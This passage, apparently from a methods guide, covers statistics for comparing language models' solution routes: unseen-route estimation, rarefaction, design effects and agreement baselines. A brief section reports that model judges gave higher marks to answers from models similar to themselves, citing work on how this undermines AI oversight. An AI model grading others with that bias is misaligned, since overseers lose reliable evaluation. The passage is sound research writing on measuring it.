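Lists of strategies don't measure how often a model would use each route when asked for a single solution. A route can appear once in a list whether the model would otherwise use it in 90% of its solutions or in 1%. On the cube problem, models A and B could both list the bijection, casework and inclusion–exclusion even though their route distributions differ. Asking for several strategies also changes the prompt, and each solution in a list can depend on the ones before it.

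The single-solution prompt avoids both difficulties, but it yields only one answer per model on each problem, so the observed share of each route is either 0 or 100%. If those answers were labeled by route, an analyst could estimate the average agreement between models over the 80 problems. Estimating a model's agreement with itself would require at least two separate samples from that model on each problem.

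### Estimating the probability of unseen routes

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count species, because a survey usually misses some of the rare ones. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies their methods to language models to estimate how many distinct outputs a model could produce but has not yet. When samples are independent, the estimate depends mainly on how many routes appear exactly once.

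*On species richness and rarefaction* (Shimadzu, 2018) gives the reasoning for estimating the missing mass, the probability that the next sample takes a new route. A route with probability p is missed in the first n − 1 samples and then used in sample n with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over all routes gives Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, the probability that sample n takes a new route. The expected number of routes seen exactly once in n samples is n times this sum, since the one use could fall on any of the n samples. If f₁ is the observed number of such routes, f₁/n therefore estimates the missing mass. Subtracting f₁/n from 1 gives the Good–Turing estimate of coverage, the probability that the next sample takes a route already seen.

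Suppose we sample model A another thirty times on the cube problem and get 18 solutions by bijection, 9 by casework, 2 by inclusion–exclusion and 1 by recursion. The recursive solution builds the tower one cube at a time and counts the ways to finish it with the remaining cubes. Recursion is the only route that appears exactly once in the sixty solutions, so the estimated missing mass is 1/60 and the coverage is about 98%. After the first thirty samples, this estimate was zero because every observed route had appeared at least three times. It was too low because model A could also use recursion.

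Guarantees for this estimate are weak in small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound by McAllester and Ortiz which says that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is at most

1/n + 2.42 √[ln(4/γ)/n].

With thirty samples, this bound allows an error of 0.96 at 95% confidence, which is nearly the whole range of a probability. With 1,000 samples, it still allows an error of 0.16. The bound holds for every distribution, so the error will usually be much smaller when a problem has only a few routes.

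A substantial missing mass can also be spread over many rare types. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes an open-weight model that answered a question about oil producers fifteen times. The observed meanings accounted for 79% of the probability, and the paper models the rest as 21 unseen meanings with a probability of 1% each. Under that assumption, another fifteen answers would contain about three of the 21 on average, and a further fifteen would probably contain different ones.

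Labelling errors directly affect the estimate. If a judge mistakes a reworded bijection for a new route, it adds a false route seen only once, which inflates f₁. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) therefore treats its curves as upper bounds on novelty when a simple word-overlap method fails to merge paraphrases. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025) explains that microbiome researchers often delete species seen only once because sequencing errors probably caused them. Deleting routes seen only once would force the estimated missing mass to zero, so it is better to read each solution that uses one.

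Schmitz and Rahmann also review methods that estimate the number of unseen types. The Chao 1 estimate is about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of types seen exactly once and exactly twice. With three routes seen once and two seen twice, this gives 9/4, or about two more routes. In their tests, simple methods of this kind tended to underestimate the number when the sample was small and the types varied greatly in frequency, so the estimate is best read as a rough lower bound.

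### Rarefaction to equal sample sizes

Model A showed four routes in sixty samples, and model B showed three in thirty. Because A had twice as many chances to show a rare route, B's count should be compared with the number of routes A would be expected to show in thirty samples. Rarefaction calculates this number by averaging the count of distinct routes over every possible set of thirty of A's sixty solutions.

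A route with m solutions is absent from a subsample only if all thirty solutions in the subsample come from the other 60 − m. This has probability C(60 − m, 30)/C(60, 30), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

| Route | Model A's solutions | Probability of appearing in a subsample of thirty |
|---|---|---|
| Bijection | 36 | 1 |
| Casework | 18 | More than 0.999 |
| Inclusion–exclusion | 5 | 0.974 |
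| Recursion | 1 | 0.500 |

The probabilities add up to 3.47 routes, compared with the three that B showed. This removes half of A's apparent advantage, and the rest depends on a single solution that used recursion.

The same formula gives the expected number of distinct routes in any smaller number of samples, N. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* uses it to estimate the number of distinct approaches in sixteen correct solutions, based on a larger set of up to 64. If each route's true share p is known, the expected number is Σ [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ], summed over all routes.

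This number depends on how often a model uses each route as well as on which routes it uses. With the shares from the original cube table, five samples would contain an average of 2.23 distinct routes for model A and 2.47 for model B, although both models use the same three. Models with different distributions can also have the same number. If A's shares for the bijection and inclusion–exclusion were swapped, the average would still be 2.23, but the most common route would be different.

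Shimadzu also describes coverage-based rarefaction, which compares samples with equal coverage instead of equal size, and shows that the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose model X uses one route 90% of the time and ten others 1% of the time each, while model Y uses three routes equally often. In ten solutions, X averages 2.0 routes and Y 2.9. To reach 99% coverage, X needs about 229 solutions and shows about ten routes, while Y needs about 11 and shows three. Equal size is suited to measuring how much variety a user would see in a few attempts, and equal coverage to measuring how many routes make up nearly all of a model's solutions.

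Extrapolation to larger samples is less reliable than rarefaction. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* recommends extrapolating to at most two or three times the size of the smallest sample when estimating the number of species.

Unequal sample sizes are most harmful when they differ systematically between the groups being compared, for example because one family's models fail more often. *Rarefaction is currently the best approach to control for uneven sequencing effort* found that this can produce false differences between groups, and that rarefaction controlled for sampling effort even when it varied by up to 97-fold. *Review and revamp of compositional data transformation* adds that equal subsamples keep observations exchangeable in permutation tests. Equal subsamples therefore matter if the analyst shuffles whole models between families.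 If the analyst shuffles individual solutions to the cube problem, every shuffle again produces one group of sixty and one of thirty, so discarding half of A's solutions is unnecessary and would only lose information.

### Testing equality when a route appears in one model

A route with no solutions from one model should stay in the contingency table, because dropping it can hide a real difference. Suppose model A uses the bijection 20 times and recursion 10 times, while model B uses the bijection 20 times and inclusion–exclusion 10 times. If the analyst keeps only the routes that both models used, every remaining solution is a bijection and the models look identical. With all three routes in the table, Pearson's statistic is 20 and the p-value is about 0.00005.

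A single use of a route is almost no evidence that two models differ. Among A's sixty samples and B's thirty, the one solution by recursion would fall in A's group in two-thirds of shuffles even if the models were identical. With thirty samples from each model, Fisher's exact test on a single route gives a p-value of 0.052 if the route appears five times in one model and never in the other, and 0.024 if it appears six times, so at least six appearances are needed for a p-value below 0.05. An analyst who picks out the route after seeing the counts also has to correct for the other routes that might have stood out.

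A permutation test on the whole table can handle the rare route without adjustment. The chi-squared approximation is doubtful because B's expected number of solutions by recursion is only 0.33. Another option is to merge rare routes into one category, choosing them only by their totals for both models combined. Merging recursion with inclusion–exclusion gives counts of 36, 18 and 6 for A and 9, 15 and 6 for B, with a Pearson statistic of 7.28 and a p-value of 0.026. The original cube table had the same shares and a p-value of 0.064, so the fall comes entirely from A's larger sample. Merging hides any difference between the models within the merged category.

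## Correlated samples from one model

The p-values for the cube problem all assume that each model chose its route independently thirty times. Thirty solutions can contain much less information than thirty independent choices. For example, if ten of them continue the same half-written solution, those ten may all follow from one choice of route. Correlation also matters when samples are spread over many problems, because a model usually has a preferred route on each problem. Ten samples on one problem therefore give less information about its general habits than one sample on each of ten problems.

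### Samples that share a context

Samples generated in fresh contexts are independent draws from the model's route distribution on that problem, unless they share something random. To save money, an analyst might have a model write one opening and then generate ten continuations. If the opening sets up a bijection, all ten will probably use it. A service that stores finished responses may also return the same solution twice. Storing only the processed prompt is harmless because the model still draws each solution separately. A worked example in the prompt can have a similar effect to a shared opening if the analyst picks one at random for each model and uses it for all of that model's samples.

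*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to tests in which experts try to provoke harmful outputs. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the previous reply, has run only one trial.

Suppose models A and B both solve the cube problem by bijection 45% of the time, by casework 40% and by inclusion–exclusion 15%. The analyst generates three openings per model and ten continuations of each, and the opening fixes the route. If two of A's openings lead to the bijection and one to casework, while one of B's leads to the bijection and two to casework, the counts are 20 and 10 for A and 10 and 20 for B. Pearson's statistic is 6.67, with a p-value of 0.01, although each model has only three independent openings. Any difference in route counts between the two sets of openings gives a significant result at the 5% level, and two models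 with this same distribution would produce such a difference 84% of the time.

Shared openings also inflate the estimated distance between models, even after the usual correction for small samples. The squared distance compares agreement within each model with agreement between them, and in this example the true value of both is 0.385. But 135 of the 435 pairs among a model's thirty samples share an opening and therefore always agree, which makes the model look less varied than it is and raises its self-agreement to 0.576 on average. Cross-model agreement stays at 0.385 because A and B never share an opening. The corrected distance therefore averages 2 × 0.576 − 2 × 0.385 = 0.38 instead of zero, nearly four times the estimate of 0.10 from the original cube counts. Averaging over more problems does not remove this bias, but calculating self-agreement only from pairs with different openings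 does.

### The design effect

Preferred routes call for a different calculation, because they matter only when the analyst combines problems. Take a category such as casework, and assume that it means the same thing on every problem. On a randomly chosen problem, the model uses it with probability Z, which averages p over the population of problems. Since Z lies between 0 and 1, Z² is never larger than Z, so the variance of Z cannot exceed p(1 − p). The intraclass correlation ρ is the fraction of this maximum that the variance reaches:

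Var(Z) = ρp(1 − p).

The intraclass correlation is the correlation between two samples on the same problem, where each sample is scored 1 if it uses casework and 0 otherwise. If Z is the model's probability of using casework on a randomly chosen problem and p is the mean of Z, each score has variance p(1 − p). Two scores from one problem have covariance E[Z²] − p², which is the variance of Z, so the correlation is Var(Z)/[p(1 − p)]. It is 0 if the model is equally likely to use casework on every problem, and 1 if on each problem it uses casework either always or never.

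Now consider m samples on one problem. The variance of the number that use casework is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

mp(1 − p) + m(m − 1)ρp(1 − p) = mp(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the samples were independent, the variance would be only mp(1 − p). The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Alonso-Revenga, Martín and Pardo (2015) derive it for any number of categories in *New improved estimators for overdispersion in models with clustered multinomial data*, assuming ρ is the same for every category. Dividing the number of samples by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would estimate the average equally well.

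With 20 problems, 10 samples on each and ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, so a model's 200 samples count as about 31 independent ones. Suppose two models each have 200 samples and the pooled table of three categories gives a Pearson statistic of 12, with a p-value of 0.0025. Dividing the statistic by 6.4 gives 1.9, with a p-value of 0.39. Taking 100 samples per problem would hardly help, because the design effect would rise to 60.4 and each model's 2,000 samples would count as about 33.

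The analyst can estimate ρ from how often two samples share a category. If pairs from different problems match at rate s and pairs from the same problem match at rate a, then ρ = (a − s)/(1 − s). For example, s = 0.40 and a = 0.76 give ρ = 0.36/0.60 = 0.6.

Measured intraclass correlations can be very high. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) had twenty models choose between two legitimate courses of action in 225 scenarios, 30 or 50 times each at temperature 0. The correlation ranged from 0.748 to 1.000, with a median of 0.985, so each model's 6,338 to 11,200 usable responses were equivalent to only 214 to 296 independent ones. Route data collected at higher temperatures should usually show lower correlations, but even a low correlation matters when there are many samples per problem. Kaur calculates a design effect of 3.4 for ρ = 0.1 and 25 samples in each group.

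*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example of why temperature matters. Suppose a model's probability of answering "true" varies uniformly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance of these probabilities is 1/12, a third of the maximum of 1/4, so ρ is 1/3. At temperature 0 the model always gives the more likely answer, so each probability becomes 0 or 1 and ρ rises to 1. With ten samples per question, the design effect would rise from 4 to 10, so lowering the temperature to get steadier answers would make the estimated average less precise.

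The same formula covers samples that share a worked example. In one model that Alonso-Revenga and colleagues describe, each sample either copies a common route, drawn with the usual frequencies, or chooses independently. If each sample copies half the time, two samples both copy a quarter of the time, so ρ is 0.25. Thirty samples on the cube problem would then have a design effect of 8.25 and be equivalent to fewer than four independent samples. The original Pearson statistic would fall from 5.5 to 0.67, with a p-value of 0.72. This correction applies if A and B received different examples. If both received the same one, the example is part of the prompt, and the uncorrected result holds for that prompt.

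### When to divide by the design effect

Dividing by 1 + (m − 1)ρ is correct when each model solves its own random set of problems. Suppose both models always use casework on one problem and a bijection on another. If A solves only the first problem, thirty times, and B solves only the second, thirty times, the counts of casework and bijection are 30 and 0 for A and 0 and 30 for B. Pearson's statistic is 60, with a p-value far below one in a trillion, although the models behave identically and the counts differ only because the problems do.

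If both models now solve each problem thirty times, each model will have 30 solutions by casework and 30 by bijection every time the analyst repeats the study. Pearson's statistic is always zero, so the test never rejects. The test is conservative, meaning that it rejects too rarely, because the preferred routes affect both models' counts in the same way and cancel out of the comparison.

When two models with equal distributions on each problem solve the same fixed problems, the variation between problems cancels, leaving only the random choice within each problem. The variance of that choice is Z(1 − Z), which has expected value p − E[Z²], or (1 − ρ)p(1 − p). Pearson's statistic from the pooled table is therefore too small by a factor of about 1 − ρ, and dividing it by the design effect would make it even smaller. The summed Pearson test and the permutation test that shuffles labels within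 each problem need no adjustment, provided the samples come from fresh contexts.

Claims about new problems are different, even if both models solved the same ones, because twenty other problems might have favoured the other model. Let r be the correlation across problems between A's and B's probabilities of using a category. If the models have equal averages and the same ρ, the correct divisor for the pooled statistic is

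1 + (m − 1)ρ − mρr.

The divisor is the full design effect when the models' preferences are unrelated (r = 0) and 1 − ρ when they coincide on every problem (r = 1). Miller derives the same reduction for accuracy scores, where comparing two models question by question is more precise if they tend to get the same questions wrong. The table shows the results of applying these divisors to a pooled statistic of 12, with 10 samples per problem and ρ = 0.6.

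| Design and claim | Divisor | Adjusted statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different problems for each model | 6.4 | 1.9 | 0.39 |
| Same problems, equal averages on new ones, r = 0 | 6.4 | 1.9 | 0.39 |
| Same problems, equal averages on new ones, r = 0.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 0.17 |
| Same problems, equality on each of them | 0.4 | 30 | 0.0000003 |

The same number can therefore be weak or strong evidence, depending on the claim. The last row is strong evidence that A and B differ on at least one of the twenty problems, which is compatible with the first three rows because those concern averages.

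### Corrections for contingency tables

Survey statisticians have long faced this problem, because people in one household or village tend to give similar answers. The Rao–Scott test, described in *On simple adjustments to chi-square tests with sample survey data* (Rao and Scott, 1987) and related papers, adjusts Pearson's statistic for the sampling design. According to the documentation for SAS statistical software, the first-order version needs only the design effects of the cell proportions and of the row and column totals. The second-order version uses the full covariance matrix, so it suits cases where some routes vary across problems much more than others better. The same adjustment works for the likelihood-ratio statistic G.

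If both models solved the same problems, each problem should form one cluster containing both models' samples. The column totals then reflect the preferences the models share, and the first-order divisor is close to 1 − ρ when the models are equal on every problem. A separate cluster for each combination of model and problem would discard this information and give roughly the full design effect.

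When each model has its own problems, the design effects may differ between models. For two categories, an R function by Lesnoff and Lancelot divides each group's counts by that group's design effect before calculating Pearson's statistic. Suppose A uses casework in 120 of 200 samples and B in 80 of 200. Without this correction, the statistic is 16, with a p-value of 0.00006. If A's design effect is 6.4 and B's is 2.8, A's counts become 18.75 out of 31.25 and B's become 28.6 out of 71.4. The statistic falls to 3.5, with a p-value of 0.06.

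In *Analysis of contingency tables under cluster sampling* (1980), Brier gives a more specific justification for dividing by one number. He assumes that each cluster's category probabilities are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates proportions that add up to one. In large samples, Pearson's statistic and G are then multiples of chi-squared variables, so one division restores the usual test. Alonso-Revenga and colleagues justify such corrections from the inflated variance alone, without assuming a Dirichlet distribution. But both approaches use the same ρ for all routes, which may not be accurate if a model uses casework on nearly every problem and recursion on only a few.

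The adjusted counts are unsuitable for exact tests, so an analyst should not run Fisher's exact test on an effective sample of 31 solutions. As Kaur points out, the design effect corrects a variance, so an effective sample size is not a real number of trials.

### Treating problems as the observations

A simpler remedy is to reduce each problem to one number, the share of A's solutions that use casework minus the share of B's. If there are K problems with equal numbers of samples, the standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of these K differences divided by √K. This standard error includes both the variation between problems and the randomness within them, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate ρ.

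Suppose the average difference over 20 problems is 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.35. The standard error is then 0.078, and a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.22. Treating 200 samples from each model as independent, with shares near a half, would instead give a standard error of 0.05 and a p-value of 0.046. Miller calls a standard error pooled over all the answers "inconsistent", because repeated answers to one question are not independent.

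The problems themselves may also come in groups, as when a benchmark contains several altered versions of one competition problem. Clustered standard errors account for this by adding to the variance the products of deviations for problems in the same group. Miller compared them with ordinary standard errors for the accuracy of Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large, which corresponds to a design effect of about 9. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large. An analysis of routes should likewise put all versions of a problem in one cluster.

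Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. Didenko and colleagues cite a common minimum of about fifty clusters, and false-positive rates of 8–12% for nominal 5% tests with 11 to 20. With so few problems, it is safer to use a permutation test that swaps all of A's and B's samples on a problem together. This test assumes that, under the null hypothesis, the two models are interchangeable on each problem. Five problems allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns of swaps, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The test needs at least six problems to give a two-sided p-value below 0.05, however many samples each problem has.

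Resampling whole problems gives confidence intervals for more complicated quantities. Chandrahas (2026) provides a routine for this in *evalci*, a Python library for comparing models. With 20 problems, the analyst draws 20 with replacement, keeps all of both models' samples for each problem drawn, recalculates the quantity, and repeats this a few thousand times. Drawing individual samples from the pooled data instead would break up the clusters and make the interval too narrow. Resampling doesn't remove the bias of plug-in distances, so the quantity should already be corrected for small samples.

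Whatever the method, a study has to state what it counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported responses more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The evaluators sampled five responses per prompt, and on one of the four prompts only about half the responses were more harmful than a refusal. The card does not give the total number of such responses among all 1,640, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response. Similarly, if a model solved each of 80 problems several times, reporting that it used recursion on 4 of them would not show what fraction of its solutions were recursive.

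### Testing a model against itself

Some dependence can't be seen in the final data, especially if a commercial service caches responses or changes during the study. The analyst can look for it by collecting two separate batches from model A and comparing them with the same prompts, judge and test used to compare A with B. Since the true difference is zero, about 5% of such comparisons should be significant at the 5% level. With independent samples, four or more of twenty problems would give p-values below 0.05 less than 2% of the time. If that happens, something other than the route distribution is separating the batches.

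The batches have to be generated separately, not split from one set of runs. Didenko and colleagues randomly split the runs from one condition to measure how much results differ under identical settings. This captures ordinary sampling noise but cannot reveal a shared context. In the example with three openings, a random split would usually put continuations of all three into both halves, and a permutation test would reject no more than 5% of the time. Two batches with their own openings would differ significantly in 84% of comparisons. Similarly, if A and B solve different problems, A's two batches should also come from different problems.

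A check that finds no sign of correlation among samples applies only to the sampling procedure it tested. If model A's responses come directly from its weights and model B's come through a service with a cache, the check must also cover B's responses.

### Crossed pairings

Comparing solutions in pairs creates another form of dependence. With five samples from each model on one problem, there are 25 ways to pair one of A's solutions with one of B's, and the proportion of pairs that use the same route estimates cross-model agreement. But each solution appears in five pairs. If B always uses the bijection, each of A's solutions matches either all five of B's or none, so the 25 pairs contain no more information than A's five solutions.

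Usually the loss is smaller. If A and B have the route shares observed on the cube problem, a pair matches with probability c = 0.35, and a single pair has variance c(1 − c) = 0.2275. Two pairs that share one of A's solutions have covariance Σ pq² − c² = 0.0105, and two that share one of B's have covariance Σ p²q − c² = 0.0325. Each pair shares A's solution with four others and B's solution with another four. The variance of the observed agreement is therefore

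[0.2275 + 4 × (0.0105 + 0.0325)]/25 = 0.016,

compared with 0.0091 for 25 independent pairs. The 25 pairings are worth about 14 independent ones. With thirty samples from each model, 900 pairings are worth about 139.

Using all the pairings is still better than matching the solutions one to one, which would leave only five pairs, but the standard error has to be calculated carefully. For a single problem, the analyst can estimate it by resampling A's solutions and B's solutions separately and recalculating the agreement each time. Estimates of self-agreement should exclude comparisons between a resampled solution and its own copy. Over many problems, it is enough to calculate one agreement rate per problem and estimate the standard error from the variation between those rates.

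## Agreement expected by chance

Many comparisons of models report how often they agree. On the cube problem, the chance that a sample from A and a sample from B used the same route (cross-model agreement) was 0.35. The chance that two samples from the same model did so (self-agreement) was 0.44 for A and 0.36 for B.

Agreement depends on how concentrated the distributions are as well as on how similar they are, so we cannot tell from 35% agreement alone whether A and B differ. Two identical models that used all three routes equally often would agree only 33% of the time. If A used the bijection in 95% of its samples and B in 75%, with casework for the rest, they would agree 72.5% of the time despite their different distributions.

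On a single problem, independent samples from two models agree at the rate their route distributions imply. The observed agreement over all 900 pairings of A's solutions with B's necessarily equals the total from multiplying the two models' observed shares for each route and adding the results. "Agreement beyond chance" therefore has no meaning on a single problem until the analyst chooses a baseline other than the models' own frequencies on that problem.

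*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. Once the mean for each problem and run was subtracted, the errors of two estimates in the same team had correlations between −0.010 and 0.032, as expected under independent sampling. But the average errors of two different models on each problem had a correlation of 0.827, or 0.64–0.67 by methods less sensitive to extreme values. This shared variation across problems counts as excess agreement only if the baseline ignores the individual problem.

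### Four baselines

Most measures of excess agreement have the form

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The result is 0 if the models agree as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Its meaning depends on how the expected agreement is calculated.

Suppose two models both use route 1 in 90% of their samples on one problem and route 2 in 90% on another. They agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 on each problem. The table compares this with four baselines. For the last baseline, suppose all other models use each problem's favoured route 80% of the time.

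| Baseline | Expected agreement | Corrected value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over routes | 0.50 | 0.64 | Do the models share a preference? |
| Frequencies pooled over problems | 0.50 | 0.64 | Do their choices vary together from problem to problem? |
| Each problem's own frequencies | 0.82 | 0 | Are the samples linked in some way? |
| Frequencies of all other models | 0.68 | 0.44 | Is this pair unusually close? |

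With K routes, the uniform baseline is 1/K, the agreement expected if at least one of the models chooses among the routes at random. Hou and Tang used a baseline of this kind for their symbolic problems, where the list of valid assignments is fixed. For solution routes, the baseline depends on which routes the analyst lists. A and B agree on the cube problem 35% of the time, with a standard error of about 4 points, which is close to the 33% expected with three listed routes. If the analyst also listed recursion, which neither model used, the baseline would fall to 25%, and the same solutions would agree 10 points more than expected.

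The pooled baseline averages each model's route frequencies over all problems, then multiplies the two models' averages for each route. Observed agreement differs from expected agreement by the covariance, across problems, between the two models' probabilities of using a route, summed over the routes. In the example, each model's probability of using route 1 is 0.4 above its average on one problem and 0.4 below it on the other. The covariance is 0.16 for each of the two routes, which adds up to the excess of 0.32.

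Like the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, this calculation requires labels that mean the same thing on every problem. Swapping the names of the two routes on the second problem would raise the pooled baseline to 0.82 and lower the corrected value from 0.64 to 0. Giving every route on every problem its own name causes the opposite error, a baseline that is too low. Over twenty problems like these, the expected agreement would be 0.82/20 = 0.041, because most pairs of labels would come from different problems, and the corrected value would be 0.81. *PriorProof* (2026), a study of novelty in formal proofs, warns that treating each proof as its own category would make chance agreement artificially tiny.

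When chance agreement is calculated from each problem's own frequencies, the excess is zero whenever the samples are independent. This baseline therefore cannot show whether models think alike, but it can reveal a fault in the sampling. To check for one, the analyst would pair samples that share a feature, such as the random seed, and test whether they agree more often than other pairs. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found a related effect within single models. Answers to different problems showed no detectable links when drawn independently, but links appeared when all the problems in one run shared a seed or a set of worked examples.

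A baseline computed from other models' route frequencies accounts for whatever makes a route popular on a particular problem. If the bijection is clearly the best way to count the towers, most models will use it, and the expected agreement between A and B will be high. But the baseline also counts as chance any agreement that comes from preferences all the models learned from the same training data. It can therefore show that two models are unusually similar compared with the others, but not that all the models are too similar.

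### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is the corrected value when expected agreement is calculated from each rater's own pooled frequencies. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of two raters who agree on 90 of 100 pieces of work. Both pass nearly everything, so independent ratings with the same frequencies would agree on 82. Kappa is therefore 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Scott's pi uses the average of the two raters' frequencies, so its expected agreement is higher whenever those frequencies differ. With the cube problem's shares as pooled frequencies, expected agreement would be 0.35 for kappa and 0.385 for pi. Pi is therefore lower than kappa when one model uses casework more often overall, so it is the better choice if the null hypothesis is that both models have the same frequencies.

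Fleiss' kappa extends the method to many raters. *Bayesian Joint Modeling of Interrater and Intrarater Reliability with Multilevel Data* (2024) gives its formula, which counts agreement among pairs of different raters on each problem. If the "raters" are repeated samples from one model, this pairwise agreement is the unbiased self-agreement, and Fleiss' kappa is essentially the intraclass correlation estimate used earlier to calculate design effects.

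Kappa can be low when agreement is nearly perfect. For *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored models on several attributes. On one attribute they agreed about 13 of 14 models, yet kappa was 0.00. This happens if one rater gives all 14 the same score and the other gives that score to 13, because the expected agreement is then also 13/14. On another attribute they agreed about all 14, and the reported kappa was again 0.00, which the formula can't produce from perfect agreement. If both raters give every model the same single score, the expected agreement is 1 and kappa is 0/0, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* correctly calls undefined.

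Analysts often call low kappa despite high agreement the kappa paradox, but kappa only measures whether two models' choices vary together. If both models use casework on 95% of samples for every problem, their choices hardly vary at all, so they do not vary together. A kappa of 0 correctly reflects this, but it is useless for measuring how similar the models are.

Two common alternatives to kappa use a different baseline. The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, depends only on the observed agreement, as *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) notes. With two categories it is twice the agreement minus one, which is equivalent to using the uniform baseline. Gwet's AC1 takes the expected agreement to be 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of one category, so the expected agreement is low when one category dominates. For the 13 agreements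 out of 14, assuming two possible scores, PABAK is 0.86 and AC1 is 0.92. Neither is a more accurate version of kappa, and an analyst who switches to one after seeing a low kappa is answering a different question.

Kappa also has a lower maximum when the raters' answers vary randomly. The two models in the earlier example have identical distributions on every problem, yet their kappa is only 0.64, because each model agrees with itself only 82% of the time. The Morisita–Horn overlap corrects for this by dividing cross-model agreement by average self-agreement, so it equals 1 in this example. *Measuring intergroup agreement and disagreement* (2018) cites Vanbelle's extension of kappa from two raters to two groups of raters, which is closer to comparing many samples from each of two models.

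### Adjusting for accuracy

When researchers compare final answers instead of routes, models can agree just because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of problems. For two models with 50% accuracy, the minimum is 25%. Raw agreement would therefore rise as models improve, even if their mistakes were unrelated.

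Their adjusted measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), is for multiple-choice problems. Observed agreement is the sum over the options of the product of the two models' probabilities, averaged over problems, so it is cross-model agreement with options in place of routes. Expected agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(m − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and m is the number of options on a problem. The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and pick the same wrong option, if they choose uniformly among the wrong ones. For two models with 90% accuracy and four options, the expected agreement is 0.813. If they actually agree 88% of the time, CAPA is (0.88 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.36.

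Goel and colleagues rejected Cohen's kappa because the options can be listed in any order, so "option A" is not a category that recurs from problem to problem. The same is true of routes with problem-specific labels. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of measure can matter considerably. In its example, two raters answer the same five of six problems correctly and give different wrong answers to the sixth. Cohen's kappa is 0.714 and Scott's pi is 0.707, but a version of CAPA for answers without fixed options is only 0.45, because it corrects for the agreement expected from the raters' accuracy.

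Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a public leaderboard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In a separate experiment, nine models marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the reference answers. The nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. For all nine, the correlation between marks and similarity remained significant after controlling for accuracy, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

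### How much the baseline should explain

CAPA treats all problems as equally hard. Two models that both succeed on easy problems and fail on hard ones will agree more often than their average accuracies imply, even if they have nothing else in common. Goel and colleagues found only slightly greater similarity on harder problems and concluded that difficulty did not explain the trend. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) tested a baseline that includes difficulty, using answers from 72 models to 14,042 problems and from 451 mostly open-weight models to 11,994 harder ones. The baseline gives each model an ability θ and each problem two parameters, a and d, and sets the probability of a correct answer to Φ(aθ + d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

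Correlations between models were much smaller with this baseline than with the baselines used by Goel and colleagues and by another study of correlated errors. Some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. This weakens claims about how much models agree beyond chance, but it is less directly relevant to the finding that similarity rises with accuracy.

A more flexible baseline is not necessarily better. Jo and colleagues prove that, if a baseline includes enough hidden characteristics of the problems, any pattern of right and wrong answers across models is consistent with independence. The per-problem baseline for routes is the extreme case because it accounts for all agreement between independent samples.

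The estimated correlation between models also depends on which models are used to fit the baseline. When Jo and colleagues fitted it to OpenAI models alone, those models appeared almost uncorrelated. Adding models from other developers increased the estimated correlation among the OpenAI models. When the baseline is fitted only to similar models, their shared successes and failures look like properties of the problems. An analyst who estimates the popularity of routes from a few closely related models would likewise mistake the models' shared preferences for properties of the problems.

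Jo and colleagues recommend deciding from theory what the baseline may explain, then checking whether the conclusion holds under every reasonable choice. For routes, the main decision is whether to treat a route's general popularity as a property of the problem and include it in the baseline. Analysts should include it if they want to know whether models A and B are closer than other pairs, but not if they suspect that all models learned the same worked solutions, because popularity is then part of what they need to explain.

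### A baseline from the remaining models

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) built a baseline from other models' answers. They took five samples per problem from each of 38 models on ten benchmarks, which gives 703 pairs of models and, for each pair, up to 25 pairings of samples per problem. They measured correlated failure as the number of pairings in which both models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number in which at least one model is wrong.

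Suppose one model gives wrong answer X three times, wrong answer Y once and the correct answer once, while another gives X twice and the correct answer three times. Both are correct in 1 × 3 = 3 of the 25 pairings, so at least one is wrong in the other 22. Both answer X in 3 × 2 = 6 of those, so the rate of shared wrong answers is 6/22, or 0.27.

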